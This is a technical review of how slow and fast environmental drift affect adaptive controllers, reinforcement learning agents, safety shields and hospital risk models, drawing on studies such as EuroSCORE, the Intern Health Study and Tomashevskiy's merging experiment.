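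The lecture slides *Gain Scheduling* present another example by Shamma and Athans, in which a system tends to oscillate at a natural frequency that depends on a parameter $\theta$ between −1 and 1. The controller adjusts to $\theta$, and the system's response to a command is satisfactory and exactly the same at every constant value of $\theta$. But if $\theta$ varies as $\cos 2t$, the system becomes unstable. This variation is twice as fast as the system's natural oscillation at $\theta = 0$, and it adds energy to the oscillation much as a child does by pumping a swing.

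In 1992, Shamma and Athans suggested that a different formulation of gain scheduling could eventually remove the restriction to slow changes. Cha, Rotkowitz and Anderson still wrote in *Gain Scheduling using Time-varying Kalman Filter for a class of LPV Systems* that the approaches then in use ensured stability only when the parameter varied slowly enough.

The same gap can arise when a team tests a trained policy in a simulator at twenty friction levels but holds each level constant during the test. The policy could work at all twenty levels and still fail while friction is changing.

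### Quiet periods and bursts

An adaptive controller estimates the properties of a system while controlling it and adjusts its actions to match. This should protect it against slow drift, but only if the data contain information about the properties that are drifting.

Suppose the car estimates the friction coefficient and starts braking 10 metres before it expects to need to. In ordinary driving it brakes too gently for the tyres to come close to slipping, so it learns nothing from these stops about how much grip is available. If its last hard stop was when friction was 0.8, the car still plans to start braking 35.5 metres from an obstacle. After 300 days friction has fallen to 0.5 and the car needs 40.8 metres, so in its next emergency it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

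Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, describes an estimator in this position as "blind" to the drift. He studied algorithms that estimate unknown parameters from the errors of their predictions, where each prediction is a weighted sum of known inputs and the parameters are the weights. The only limit on the parameters is that they stay within a known range and drift no faster than a given speed. He proved that a large error can recur forever, however low the speed limit is. The proof constructs the bad case as follows:

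1. Informative inputs continue until the estimates are accurate, while the true parameters are at one end of their range.
2. The inputs fall to zero. The prediction is now correct whatever the parameters are, so the estimates stay where they are while the true parameters drift to the other end of the range.
3. A large input arrives in the direction in which the parameters have moved. The prediction is now wrong by the size of the input multiplied by the full width of the range.
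4. The cycle starts again from the new position.

Drift that is ten times slower produces an equally large error after a quiet period ten times as long. This is a worst case, and regular informative data prevent it. If the car makes one hard test stop every 30 days, its friction estimate is never wrong by more than 0.03, apart from measurement error, and the extra 10 metres are ample. Drift is therefore slow enough for an adaptive system if little changes between informative observations.

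Estimates can also drift when the system is not changing. Brian Anderson analysed how this drift leads to bursts of instability in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). During steady operation the data contain little information, so small disturbances can gradually push the estimates away from their true values. Nothing seems wrong until the controller, which relies on these estimates, makes the system unstable. The system then swings violently, which produces informative data. The estimates improve, the swings die down, and another quiet period begins. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this slow instability of the adaptation process as a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

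Bursts are easy to overlook in average results because they are short. Tsakalis notes that the usual guarantees for adaptive controllers concern root-mean-square error, a kind of average over time, and that a controller with a good average can still have large peaks. One partial remedy is a dead zone, in which the algorithm ignores errors below a threshold so that small disturbances cannot move the estimates. This can prevent bursts when the system is fixed, but Tsakalis proved that it does not guarantee this when the parameters drift. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) included bursting among the failures that he thought researchers had to explain and remedy before people could have confidence in adaptive control.

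A reinforcement learning agent can have the same problem if it stops exploring, so DAL, the bandit method with a built-in change detector, takes extra actions.

### Tipping points

If the worn car gets new tyres, it can stop safely again at once. Some systems do not recover so easily after they cross a threshold. A simple example is

$$\dot{x} = x - x^3 + h$$

where $x$ is the state of the system and $h$ is an outside condition that changes slowly. One can picture $x$ as the position of a ball that rolls towards the bottom of a valley. At $h = 0$ there are two valleys, with their lowest points at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. If the ball starts in the upper one, at $x = 1$, and $h$ falls, the valley becomes shallower and eventually disappears:

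| Condition $h$ | Resting position of the ball | Recovery rate after a small push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 1.32 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 | 3.01 |

The upper valley disappears at $h \approx -0.385$, and the ball rolls all the way to the lower one. If $h$ falls by 0.001 per unit of time, most of this jump happens around time 404, when $h$ is about −0.404. If $h$ falls 1,000 times more slowly, most of the jump happens around time 385,100, when $h$ is about −0.3851. Slower drift delays the jump, but the jump is just as large and happens at a value of $h$ closer to the tipping point. Returning $h$ to −0.38 does not bring the ball back, because the lower valley still exists and the ball stays there until $h$ rises above +0.385.

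Desoer's theorem is consistent with this, because it requires the system to remain stable by a fixed margin. As $h$ approaches the tipping point, the recovery rate falls towards zero. The drift that the system can tolerate falls with the square of that rate, so a drift that was slow enough at the start eventually becomes too fast. The two-timescale argument for a fast learner also fails at the tipping point, because it requires a stable point that never moves abruptly.

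After a small push, the ball takes about ten times as long to return at $h = -0.38$ as at $h = 0$, so an engineer who measures recovery times could notice the danger before the jump, just as they could notice the car's distance to spare shrinking before the first crash. But there may be little warning if $h$ starts close to the tipping point, or if a large disturbance pushes the ball out of a shallow valley.

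### How far this applies to reinforcement learning

Control theory applies most directly to a trained policy that steers a physical system without further learning. Such a policy is a fixed controller, and the system often behaves approximately linearly near its target. The theorems then concern whether deviations from the target grow or die out. A policy can keep every deviation small and still earn a poor return, for example by using too much fuel.

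Episode length also matters. In the non-stationary MDP of Chandak and colleagues, the rules change only between episodes, and each episode starts afresh. Every episode is therefore a frozen system, so the instability that Markus and Yamabe found cannot occur within it. That instability could occur in a robot that runs for months without a reset while its environment changes.

Resets between episodes do not prevent a gradual loss of margin. In the braking example, the friction coefficient carries over from one day to the next. A learner's estimates also carry over between episodes, so outdated estimates can still cause a burst of errors.

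The pole-balancing policy that Pettet and colleagues tested seemed to have a failure threshold somewhere between twice and five times normal gravity. Their frozen-lake policy showed no such threshold, so not every policy has one. If gravity had risen slightly in each episode instead of all at once, the same fixed pole-balancing policy would have failed in the same way, after many episodes with perfect scores.

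## Slow drift in deployed systems

Deployed systems provide direct evidence about slow drift only if someone measured both how fast conditions changed and how far performance fell. Hospital risk models have long records of this kind, although they are not reinforcement learning. A trial of phone messages for junior doctors provides a shorter record that can be used to train a reinforcement learning method.

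### Phone messages for junior doctors

Li and colleagues applied their stationarity test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, a trial with doctors in their first year of training in the United States. Each week for 26 weeks, an app randomized whether to send each doctor messages encouraging physical activity, with a one-in-four chance of sending them. Fitbit trackers recorded steps and sleep, and the doctors reported their mood. No agent was learning during the trial, but the data fit the standard model. The state is the doctor's recent steps, sleep and mood, the action is whether to send activity messages, and the reward is the week's average daily step count.

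People may get used to such messages or tire of them, so a message that helps at first may later do harm. Li and colleagues cite HeartSteps, an earlier trial of activity suggestions, as evidence of this. They treated the first 22 weeks as the past and trained one policy on all of them. They trained another on only the weeks since the last change that their test had detected. From the remaining four weeks they then estimated how many steps a day each policy would have produced:

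| Specialty | Doctors | Trial's random messages | Policy from all 22 weeks | Policy from weeks since the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | 7,824 | 8,108 | 8,237 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | 7,731 | 7,925 | 7,883 |
| Family practice | 125 | 7,968 | 8,063 | 8,063 (no change found) |

These figures use a discount factor of 0.9. In emergency medicine, ignoring the change reduced the daily step count by 129, or 1.6%, and by 168 with a discount factor of 0.95. In paediatrics, discarding the older data reduced it by 42 or 112 steps. Li and colleagues think conditions in paediatrics changed at least twice and ended up close to where they had been, so the older weeks were still informative. In every specialty, the policy that ignored all changes still did better than the trial's random messages.

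This mildly supports the belief that one can ignore drift, but nobody measured how fast the doctors' responses changed. The test places the latest change in emergency medicine at about week 16, and the shift may have taken a few days or two months. Li and colleagues found it after the trial had ended, and no doctor received messages chosen by the learned policies. The estimates use only four weeks of data and were published without margins of error, so differences of 1–2% could be due to chance.

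### Traffic signals

Traffic is a common example of a changing environment, but *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2020) studied it in a simulator, with abrupt rather than slow changes. At each of 16 junctions, a Q-learning agent decided when to change the lights. Every 20,000 steps, the traffic switched between an equal flow in both directions and a flow three times as heavy on the west–east roads as on the north–south ones. The total number of vehicles stayed the same.

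When the agents stopped learning at the first switch, waiting times rose rapidly and kept fluctuating. Agents that continued to learn, and could observe both the queue at their junction and the traffic approaching it, recovered quickly. When the uneven flow returned later, their performance did not drop. Agents that could observe only the queue had to relearn a pattern they had already met, and with a coarser measure of the queue, waiting times as much as tripled after a switch. Like the coloured display on the slot machine, the better sensors helped agents tell which conditions they were in.

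Alegre and colleagues conclude that fixed signal timings are inadequate where traffic may change "slowly or abruptly", but their experiment supports this only for abrupt change.

### Ten years of hospital risk models

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient will, for example, die after an operation. It doesn't choose actions, but it relies on a similar assumption, that the relation between a patient's data and the outcome stays as it was when researchers built the model. Its performance has two aspects:

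- Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. The usual measure, the c-statistic, is the probability that a patient who had the outcome received a higher estimate than one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.
- Calibration is whether the estimates match actual frequencies. Among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10% should have the outcome.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases in which researchers followed models for about a decade. One case involved models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, and the other involved EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery.

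| | Kidney-injury models | EuroSCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2003–2012 | 2001–2011 |
| Actual rate at the start and end | 7.7%, 6.2% | 4.1%, 2.8% |
| Average predicted rate at the start and end | increasingly too high | 5.6%, 7.6% |
| c-statistic | about 0.75 throughout | 0.79–0.85, with no steady decline |

In these records, EuroSCORE's average overestimate of the death rate grew from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points in ten years, a rough average of less than a thousandth of a point per day. Although this drift was slow, the predicted death rate was 2.7 times the actual one by the end of the decade.

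*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven statistical and machine learning methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission. All seven kept their ability to rank patients, but their calibration deteriorated. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) followed the mortality models through 28 consecutive three-month periods, often enough to distinguish a steady decline from a single jump.

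Whether this drift did harm depends on how a hospital used the estimates. A ward that gave extra attention to its 20 highest-risk patients would have lost almost nothing, because EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before. A surgeon who discussed alternatives with every patient whose estimated risk exceeded 10% would have been badly misled. If EuroSCORE overestimated everyone's risk in the same proportion, an estimate of 10% meant a true risk of about 7% at the start of the period and less than 4% at the end.

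The drift would also have weakened any safety check that used EuroSCORE as a benchmark. Suppose a hospital with typical patients passes if its death rate is below the predicted rate. In 2001 it could pass with a death rate up to 1.4 times the national average, and in 2011 up to 2.7 times. A hospital where 5% of patients died would have passed in 2011, although the national average was 2.8%. The safety test with a fixed minimum had the same fault.

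### How long such a drift would take to notice

Neither record shows how long a monitor would have taken to raise an alarm, because in both cases researchers analysed years of data afterwards. The formula for the ideal change detector gives an idea. EuroSCORE's overestimate grew by about 0.33 percentage points a year. With an average death rate of 3.5%, the outcome of one operation has a variance of about 0.034. The detector would need the following time to notice that the overestimate was growing:

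| Data available | Operations a year | Time until the alarm | Growth in the overestimate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 1,000 | 4.5 years | 1.5 points |
| National register | 30,000 | 1.5 years | 0.5 points |

A real detector would take longer. Pooling data across hospitals helps if they all drift in the same way. A hospital could also have noticed sooner that the predictions had been too high from the start, but it would not have learned from this that they were getting worse.

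According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, only a small number of recent reports describe how hospitals monitor models in daily use. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) analyses four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained these systems or changed their thresholds during the study, so it shows what happens when a system is left alone.

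None of the four systems kept the performance it had shown before deployment. Calibration often deteriorated before discrimination did, as in the older records. Monitoring based on outcomes was slow because staff had to wait for each outcome to occur and be documented. Missing inputs and late data were earlier signs of trouble. A month's delay in recording deaths makes little difference when a drift takes years to detect, but it could be serious after a sudden change.

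Kopanitsa tracked performance month by month but did not set out to compare slow and sudden causes. The declines were more closely associated with changes in how staff and software supplied the data than with changes in the patients. Changes in the data supply can be abrupt, for instance when a hospital replaces a form or reorganises its laboratory. A steady decline in a chart of monthly averages may therefore consist of several small, sudden drops, so the four systems are only weak evidence about slow drift. The systems are also anonymous, which makes the results hard for other researchers to check.

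### Drift that leaves performance intact

A model can stay accurate when its patients change. If it estimates the correct risk at every age and the average patient gets older, its predictions and the actual event rate both rise. It becomes less accurate when the risk at a given age changes. Both kinds of change seem to have affected EuroSCORE. Patients became older and more often had a recent heart attack, which raised the predictions, while deaths fell. Better anaesthesia and surgery are a likely reason for the fall in deaths, and may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on sicker patients.

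In reinforcement learning, the same distinction applies between the mix of states and the rules of the environment. A monitor that tracks only the inputs can therefore raise an alarm when the policy needs no correction and miss a change in the rules.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes a way to find the changes that matter in a model used across the US veterans' health system. For each input, the researchers measured the difference between the first and last year in standard deviations, and called a shift large if it reached 0.1. A rise in the share of patients with diabetes from 20% to 24% would be about that size. They also considered how strongly each input affects the predicted risk, because even a large shift in an input that the model barely uses will do little. They then retrained the model without the suspect inputs to see how much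 drift remained. Comparing the first and last year shows how far an input shifted, but not whether the change was gradual.

Some models have stayed useful for years without an update. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, built models to predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals with about 370,000 cases between them. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later years, up to 2021. How well the models ranked patients by risk did not differ significantly between years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury.

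They also measured net benefit, which combines useful and needless alerts into one number. If a doctor would treat anyone with a risk of at least 10%, a needless alert counts one ninth as much as a useful one. With 60 useful and 180 needless alerts among 1,000 patients, the net benefit is 60/1,000 minus 20/1,000, or 0.04. Net benefit did not change significantly between years at the thresholds that mattered to doctors, so the shifts in calibration apparently did little harm to decisions.

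This is the hospital evidence that best supports the belief, because it measures the consequences for decisions as well as the accuracy of the estimates. But the test period was only three or four years, and the models ran on past records. One hospital had about 2,800 sepsis cases in 13 years of data, or 1.5% of all cases, so the statistical tests could have missed a modest decline. Some of the authors work for Dedalus HealthCare, a supplier of hospital software.

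The COVID-19 pandemic was a much faster change. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues saw neither a decline in performance nor a surge in alerts, but they mention another hospital that shut down a sepsis model after its alert rate more than doubled. Such a surge is disruptive but hard to miss. The kidney-injury models' overestimates grew over nine years without any such signal.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that monitoring performance alone was not a good way to detect the change in chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived. How well the other methods worked depended heavily on the number of images. A change in the images that doesn't affect performance is harmless to a hospital that cares only about accurate diagnoses, but it can still be a useful warning where nobody will know the correct diagnoses for months.

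*High Time for Pathology AI* treats declining performance over time as a possible risk, "rather than a universal or inevitable event". It cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets, but warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will get worse. A decline can also be too small to affect any decision.

### When a system changes its own environment

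The drift described so far came mostly from outside the system. A deployed system can also change the people or machines it interacts with, and then the data engineers use to evaluate it depend on its own earlier actions.

Van Calster and colleagues point out that a successful risk model can make its own predictions wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of kidney injury for each of 100 patients. Their doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, and 20 patients are injured instead of 40. The model now seems to predict twice as many injuries as occur. If engineers retrain it on these outcomes, it will predict a 20% risk for each of the next 100 similar patients. Doctors who treat only patients above 30% then leave them untreated, and 40 are injured.

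ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a study of three scenarios of this kind. In one, a model that predicts deaths lost 8–15% of its specificity, its ability to recognise patients who will survive, after doctors had used a kidney-injury model. In another, two models used together reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1–28%. In every scenario, retrained models did worse than the original. The researchers recommend recording how and when predictions influence treatment, because outcomes alone cannot show whether a model is wrong or has helped to prevent what it predicted. Influence on treatment cannot explain the results for the kidney-injury models that Davis compared, because those models ran on past records.

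A recommender can have the opposite effect and make its own choices look right. Suppose users click on celebrity stories and political news with a probability of 0.5 each. Every day, the probability rises by 0.001 for whichever kind the system mostly shows and falls by 0.001 for the other. If the system starts with celebrity stories, their click rate will be 0.7 after 200 days, and the rate for news will be 0.3. A safety test on recent data would then correctly reject a switch to news. If the system had started with news, the same test would have rejected a switch to celebrity stories. In both cases, someone monitoring the click rate would see steady improvement and no reason for alarm.

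How quickly users respond to a new policy also affects how well a trial predicts the long-run click rate. Suppose a policy immediately raises the click rate from 0.50 to 0.54, but users gradually tire of it and the rate settles at 0.44. If the gap between the current rate and 0.44 shrinks by 1% each day, the rate is still 0.51 after a 30-day trial and drops below 0.50 on day 51. If users respond ten times more slowly, the rate is 0.537 at the end of the trial and doesn't drop below 0.50 until day 511. The slower response gives the company extra clicks for longer, but makes the trial a worse guide to the final result.

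### Predicting a policy's effect on its own future

To evaluate a policy that causes drift, one has to predict what would happen if it were used, including how it would change the environment. The robot in the 2023 paper by Chandak and colleagues earns 8 for walking and 10 for running. Suppose that each day of running lowers all later rewards by 1%. After 23 days, a robot that always runs earns less per day than one that always walks, and after 48 days it has earned less in total. After 300 days, it has earned 951, compared with 2,400 for walking.

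SPIN would not detect this because it assumes that change comes from outside the agent. After the robot has run every day for 100 days, a day of walking would earn 2.9 and a day of running 3.7. Extending these trends by another 100 days gives 1.1 for walking and 1.3 for running, which suggests that the robot should run. But the reward for walking fell because the robot was running. If the robot switches to walking, that reward stays at 2.9.

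Chandak and colleagues propose a method called OPEN, which estimates the effect of the policy itself on its later performance:

1. For every past episode, it uses importance sampling to estimate how the policy would have performed.
2. It pairs each estimate with the one for the following episode.
3. It gives more weight to a pair if the policy would have been likely to take the actions recorded in the first of the two episodes. These pairs show how performance changes when the policy is in use.
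4. From the weighted pairs, it learns a rule that predicts the next episode's performance from the current one.
5. It applies this rule repeatedly to forecast later episodes.

If the robot walked on some days and ran on others, OPEN would base its forecast for walking on what happened after the days it walked. Performance stayed the same after those days, so OPEN would forecast no decline. For running, it would forecast a decline of 1% a day. If the robot had only ever run, OPEN would have no data for the walking forecast.

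The estimates in the first step are noisy. If the robot chooses between walking and running with equal probability and walking is worth 8, importance sampling estimates walking's value as 16 on days when it walked and 0 on days when it ran. These estimates are right on average, but noise in the current estimate makes ordinary regression underestimate how strongly current performance predicts the next day's performance. If the noise has three times the variance of the true performance, performance that fully persists appears to persist only a quarter as strongly. The forecasts then quickly return to the historical average, much like those of a method that assumes stationarity. Slow drift worsens the underestimate because true performance varies less over a record of the same length.

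OPEN corrects for this with an instrumental variable, a quantity that is related to the true performance but not to the noise in its current estimate. An estimate from an earlier episode can serve as one if the noise in the two estimates is independent. In simulations based on real applications, OPEN often predicted future performance much better than earlier methods, even when the agent's actions caused none of the change.

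OPEN still assumes that the way performance changes from one episode to the next stays fixed, which Chandak and colleagues call higher-order stationarity. If the motors wear faster as they age, a rule learned from a new robot will overestimate how well an old one will perform. They also assume that past performance is enough to predict the next change. A robot might get a reward of 7 for walking because its motors are worn or because the floor is wet, and only the floor will dry by itself. Looking at several past episodes can help distinguish the two causes.

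Small errors also build up when OPEN applies its rule many times. If it estimates that each day of running cuts later earnings by 0.5% instead of the true 1%, it predicts that running will still earn 2.2 a day after 300 days, when the true figure is 0.5.

The messages in the Intern Health Study may have caused drift of this kind, if doctors responded less because they had already received so many. Li and colleagues let the rules depend on the week but not on how many messages a doctor had received. A policy that sends messages more often than the trial did could therefore tire doctors sooner than the analysis suggests. Because the trial sent messages at random, researchers can compare doctors who happened to get many with those who got few. But most doctors got activity messages in only 2 to 11 of the 26 weeks, so the data contain almost no evidence about a policy that sends them every week.

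## Whether fast change is the greater danger, and the safeguards for each

An agent that keeps learning needs time to recover after the environment changes. If the next change comes before it has recovered, it may never behave safely. On this view, fast change is the greater danger. Tomashevskiy therefore proposes a safeguard that restricts what the agent may do when the environment is about to change faster than the agent can adjust.

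### Adjustment speed as a constraint

The rule relies on the ratio introduced earlier, between the forecast change and the agent's capacity to recover. At each step, Tomashevskiy's method does the following:

1. A neural network summarises the latest transitions as a point in an abstract space, so that similar conditions, such as two periods of dense traffic, give nearby points.
2. A second network forecasts where this point will be ten updates later. The distance between the two points is the forecast change.
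3. The method divides this distance by the recovery capacity, which it calibrates from training runs. It collects the changes after which the agent's rate of safety violations stayed below a tolerated level for 1,000 steps, and takes a quantile of their sizes.
4. If the ratio $\rho$ exceeds 1, the method lowers the limit on an action's predicted risk from its usual value $\tau_0$ to $\tau_0 - \lambda(\rho - 1)$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it reacts.
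5. A shield, which is a filter between the policy and the environment, replaces any action above the limit with the least risky permitted one. If no action qualifies, it uses a cautious fallback.

With $\tau_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a ratio of 3 lowers the limit to 0.3. The shield then blocks an action with a predicted risk of 0.4, which it would normally allow.

The calibration leaves out changes the agent didn't recover from. If the agent recovered from five of ten changes of a certain size, the five failures don't affect its measured capacity. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the agent has recovered from a change of this size before, not that it usually does.

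Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a highway. The traffic switched at random between regimes that differed in density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise, with a probability of 0.5 at every step. Each version of the agent trained for 20,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. One version had no safeguard, one had only the shield, and one had only a penalty that lowered the reward for risky actions when the ratio exceeded 1. The full method had both. The table gives the percentage of steps with a safety violation, with 95% confidence intervals:

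| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 7.0 ± 0.5 | 8.4 ± 0.4 |
| Penalty only | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 6.0 ± 0.5 | 4.2 ± 2.7 |
| Shield only | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 1.7 |
| Both | 4.4 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 0.3 | 5.4 ± 1.0 |

The full method reduced early violations by 36%, and the shield alone did best on the other two measures. But the table does not show that violations cluster after a change. About 500 further switches occur within the first 1,000 steps after any switch, and without a safeguard the violation rate was the same early and late. The switches are also random, so no method can predict when the next one will come. The safeguards may have worked mainly by making the car more cautious in general. Tomashevskiy does not fully analyse how well the car did its task, so the car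 may have gained some of its safety by merging less well.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The worst 1,000 steps in a run must have at least as many violations as an average 1,000 steps, but they have fewer in the rows for the penalty and the shield alone. At least one of these columns does not match its published definition.

Tomashevskiy also varied how often the traffic switched. The full method had fewer early violations than the unprotected agent at every frequency, though the gap did not grow or shrink steadily with frequency. Even at the lowest frequency, the traffic switched about every 100 steps, and every switch was abrupt. The experiment did not test slow drift, so it doesn't show that fast change is more dangerous than slow change.

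### The same swing at two speeds

The insulin example shows that the speed of change can have opposite effects on slow recovery and the approval of a worse policy. Suppose that the effect of one unit of insulin swings between 35 and 65 milligrams per decilitre, starting at 50 and rising first. A full cycle takes 600 days in the slow case, a drift of 0.1 per day, and eight days in the fast case, a drift of 7.5 per day. The patient's glucose is 320 and the target is still 120, so the doctor's reference policy prescribes four units.

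The first case is an agent that keeps learning and sets the dose from its average estimate over the last 24 days. Under slow drift, this average lags the true effect by about 1.2, and apart from noise the readings stay within about 7 of the target. Under fast change, the 24 days cover three full swings, so the average is always 50 and the agent always prescribes four units. Once per swing, the effect reaches 65 and the reading falls to 60, which is dangerously low. A one-day window would follow the swing more closely, but each day's estimate has a typical error of 10. If the agent estimates 47.5 on a day when the true effect is 65, the reading falls to 46.

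Now suppose that the agent's policy is fixed and that on day 300 a safety test compares the reference policy with a candidate that prescribes 3.48 units, the right dose for an effect of 57.5. The test uses the whole record. The table leaves out noise:

| | Slow swing | Fast swing |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss to day 300, reference policy | 30 | 30 |
| Average miss to day 300, candidate | 13 | 33 |
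| Result of the test | approved | rejected |
| Average miss over the next 300 days, reference policy | 30 | 30 |
| Average miss over the next 300 days, candidate | 52 | 33 |

In the slow case, the candidate becomes worse than the reference policy at about day 265, but it still looks excellent at day 300 because the average effect over those 300 days is 57.5. It keeps passing the test until about day 535. In the fast case, the record contains many full swings, and the test correctly rejects the candidate.

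The agent that keeps learning is therefore safe under slow change but not under fast change, while the safety test fails only under slow change. The fast failure is more urgent here because a reading of 60 needs treatment at once, whereas the wrongly approved policy leaves the patient's glucose too high for months, at worst 198 instead of 180. Fast change remains dangerous even when the test correctly rejects the new policy, because the doctor's own dose also produces a reading of 60 in every swing. The test is only meant to ensure that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

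An adjustment-speed constraint would catch the fast failure but not the slow one. Suppose the agent has recovered safely from changes of up to 5 in the effect of a unit, and the forecast looks ten days ahead. The fast swing can change the effect by 15 in that time, which is 3 times the largest change the agent has safely recovered from. The slow drift changes it by 1, or 0.2 times that amount, however far the effect has already moved. The low ratio is correct for an agent that adjusts every day, but with a fixed policy the constraint misses the accumulated drift, as would a change detector that compares one week with the next.

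### Two safeguards tested on gradual change

One alternative to forecasting the drift is to prepare for its worst possible direction. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent always knows the environment's current rules and a cap on how fast they can change, but not how they will change. Their planner treats the environment as an opponent:

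1. It builds a tree of possible futures from the current state.
2. For a point $t$ steps ahead, it considers every set of rules within $t$ times the cap of today's rules.
3. It assumes that each action will meet the least favourable of these.
4. It takes the action with the best worst case, observes the new rules and plans again.

One experiment compared three planners on a small grid where an agent starts between two goals, each across a bridge lined with holes. The goal on the right is closer. Over time, one or both bridges grew slippery, until the agent could slip to either side with a probability of up to 0.45. The first planner assumed that the current rules would last forever, which is the stationarity assumption, and always sent the agent right. Its return was high if only the left bridge became slippery and low if only the right one did. The second, a worst-case planner, always sent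 the agent left, even when the drift made the right-hand route the better choice. Its returns varied less with the direction of the drift, and its average over the worst 5% of outcomes was the best of the three, better even than that of the third planner, which was given the future rules.

This change was gradual but not slow, since no episode lasted more than ten steps. The method would also be hard to use for long-term drift because its computation grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. With ten states and four actions, each further step multiplies the number of branches by up to 40, so six steps can produce about four billion.

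For states beyond the end of the tree, Lecarpentier and Rachelson give a bound on how much a state's value can change, but it is too low. In the earlier example with a permanent slip and $\gamma = 0.99$, if the two states are one unit apart, their formula gives a maximum loss of 0.05, but the true loss is 9.4. The proof omits the possibility that neighbouring states have very different values. The bridge experiment did not rely on this bound, because its trees reached the end of every episode.

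The older the latest measurement is, the more performance can be lost by preparing for the worst. Suppose a doctor wants to be certain that a patient's reading of 220 never falls below 90, and knows only that one unit lowered the reading by 50 when last measured and that this effect changes by at most 0.1 per day. After 30 days the effect is at most 53, so the usual two units are still safe. After 300 days it could be 80, so the doctor can prescribe only about 1.6 units. If the effect is still 50, that dose brings the patient to about 139 instead of 120.

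Predictive control avoids some of this caution by updating its model as it goes. At each step, the controller plans a short sequence of actions that keeps the system within its limits, carries out the first action and plans again. The controller in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) also measures "surprise", which is high when the model gave the latest observation a low probability. When surprise is high, the controller updates its model and keeps the system further from its limits. Unlike Tomashevskiy's ratio, surprise depends on how far the environment has moved from the model, so it can build up during a slow drift that the model fails to follow.

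Unusually, Nuchkrua and Boonto tested the same change at two speeds. In a simulation with two state variables, the rules either switched at step 300 or moved gradually to the same end point, covering half the distance in about 83 steps and 95% in 360. Their controller had to follow a wave that repeated every 100 steps, and in both cases it did so well and stayed within its limits. A controller with a fixed model tracked the wave less accurately after the change. One with fixed safety margins also respected the limits, but was more cautious than necessary.

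These results suggest that a controller that updates its model can handle gradual drift, but the test was mild. The simulated system returns to rest by itself before the change, and does so even faster afterward. The drift in the simulation also levelled off. Because the method's update steps shrink over time, it would eventually fall behind a drift that continued. The results appear only as graphs, so they don't show which speed of change caused more harm.

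### Safeguards built for separate changes

Other safeguards treat change as a series of distinct conditions. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider robots whose behaviour depends on a property they cannot observe, such as friction, that often differs between episodes. Before deployment, they train a set of neural networks whose weighted sum predicts the next state. During a run, the method quickly fits only the weights to recent transitions, without retraining the networks. Both the policy and the shield use these weights as a description of current conditions.

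The shield predicts where each possible action would lead and adds a margin for error. It sets the margin with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the sizes of past errors. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. This margin is valid if the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Under steady drift, the newest errors may tend to be the largest, which would make the margin too small. An adaptive version of conformal prediction adjusts the margin as new errors arrive.

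Kwon and colleagues report fewer safety violations than competing methods on simulated robots, including under conditions that did not occur in training, with only a modest increase in computing time. They mention no test on gradual drift in their abstract, and they define their formal safety target for one fixed value of the hidden parameter at a time. If friction changes little within an episode, the method might follow it well. It would be less reliable if friction eventually drifted far outside the range covered in training.

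*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes continuous drift. It describes filters that give every state a safety score, which is positive if the robot can still avoid a failure from there. When a sensor reports a new obstacle or stronger wind, the method corrects the old scores instead of recomputing them all. One version first shrinks the set of states marked safe until every state in it is safe, then enlarges it where possible. Tonkens and colleagues prove that the number of states wrongly marked safe never rises during this repair. They say they cannot guarantee the robot's safety during a harmful change, because it may already be in one of those states when the change happens.

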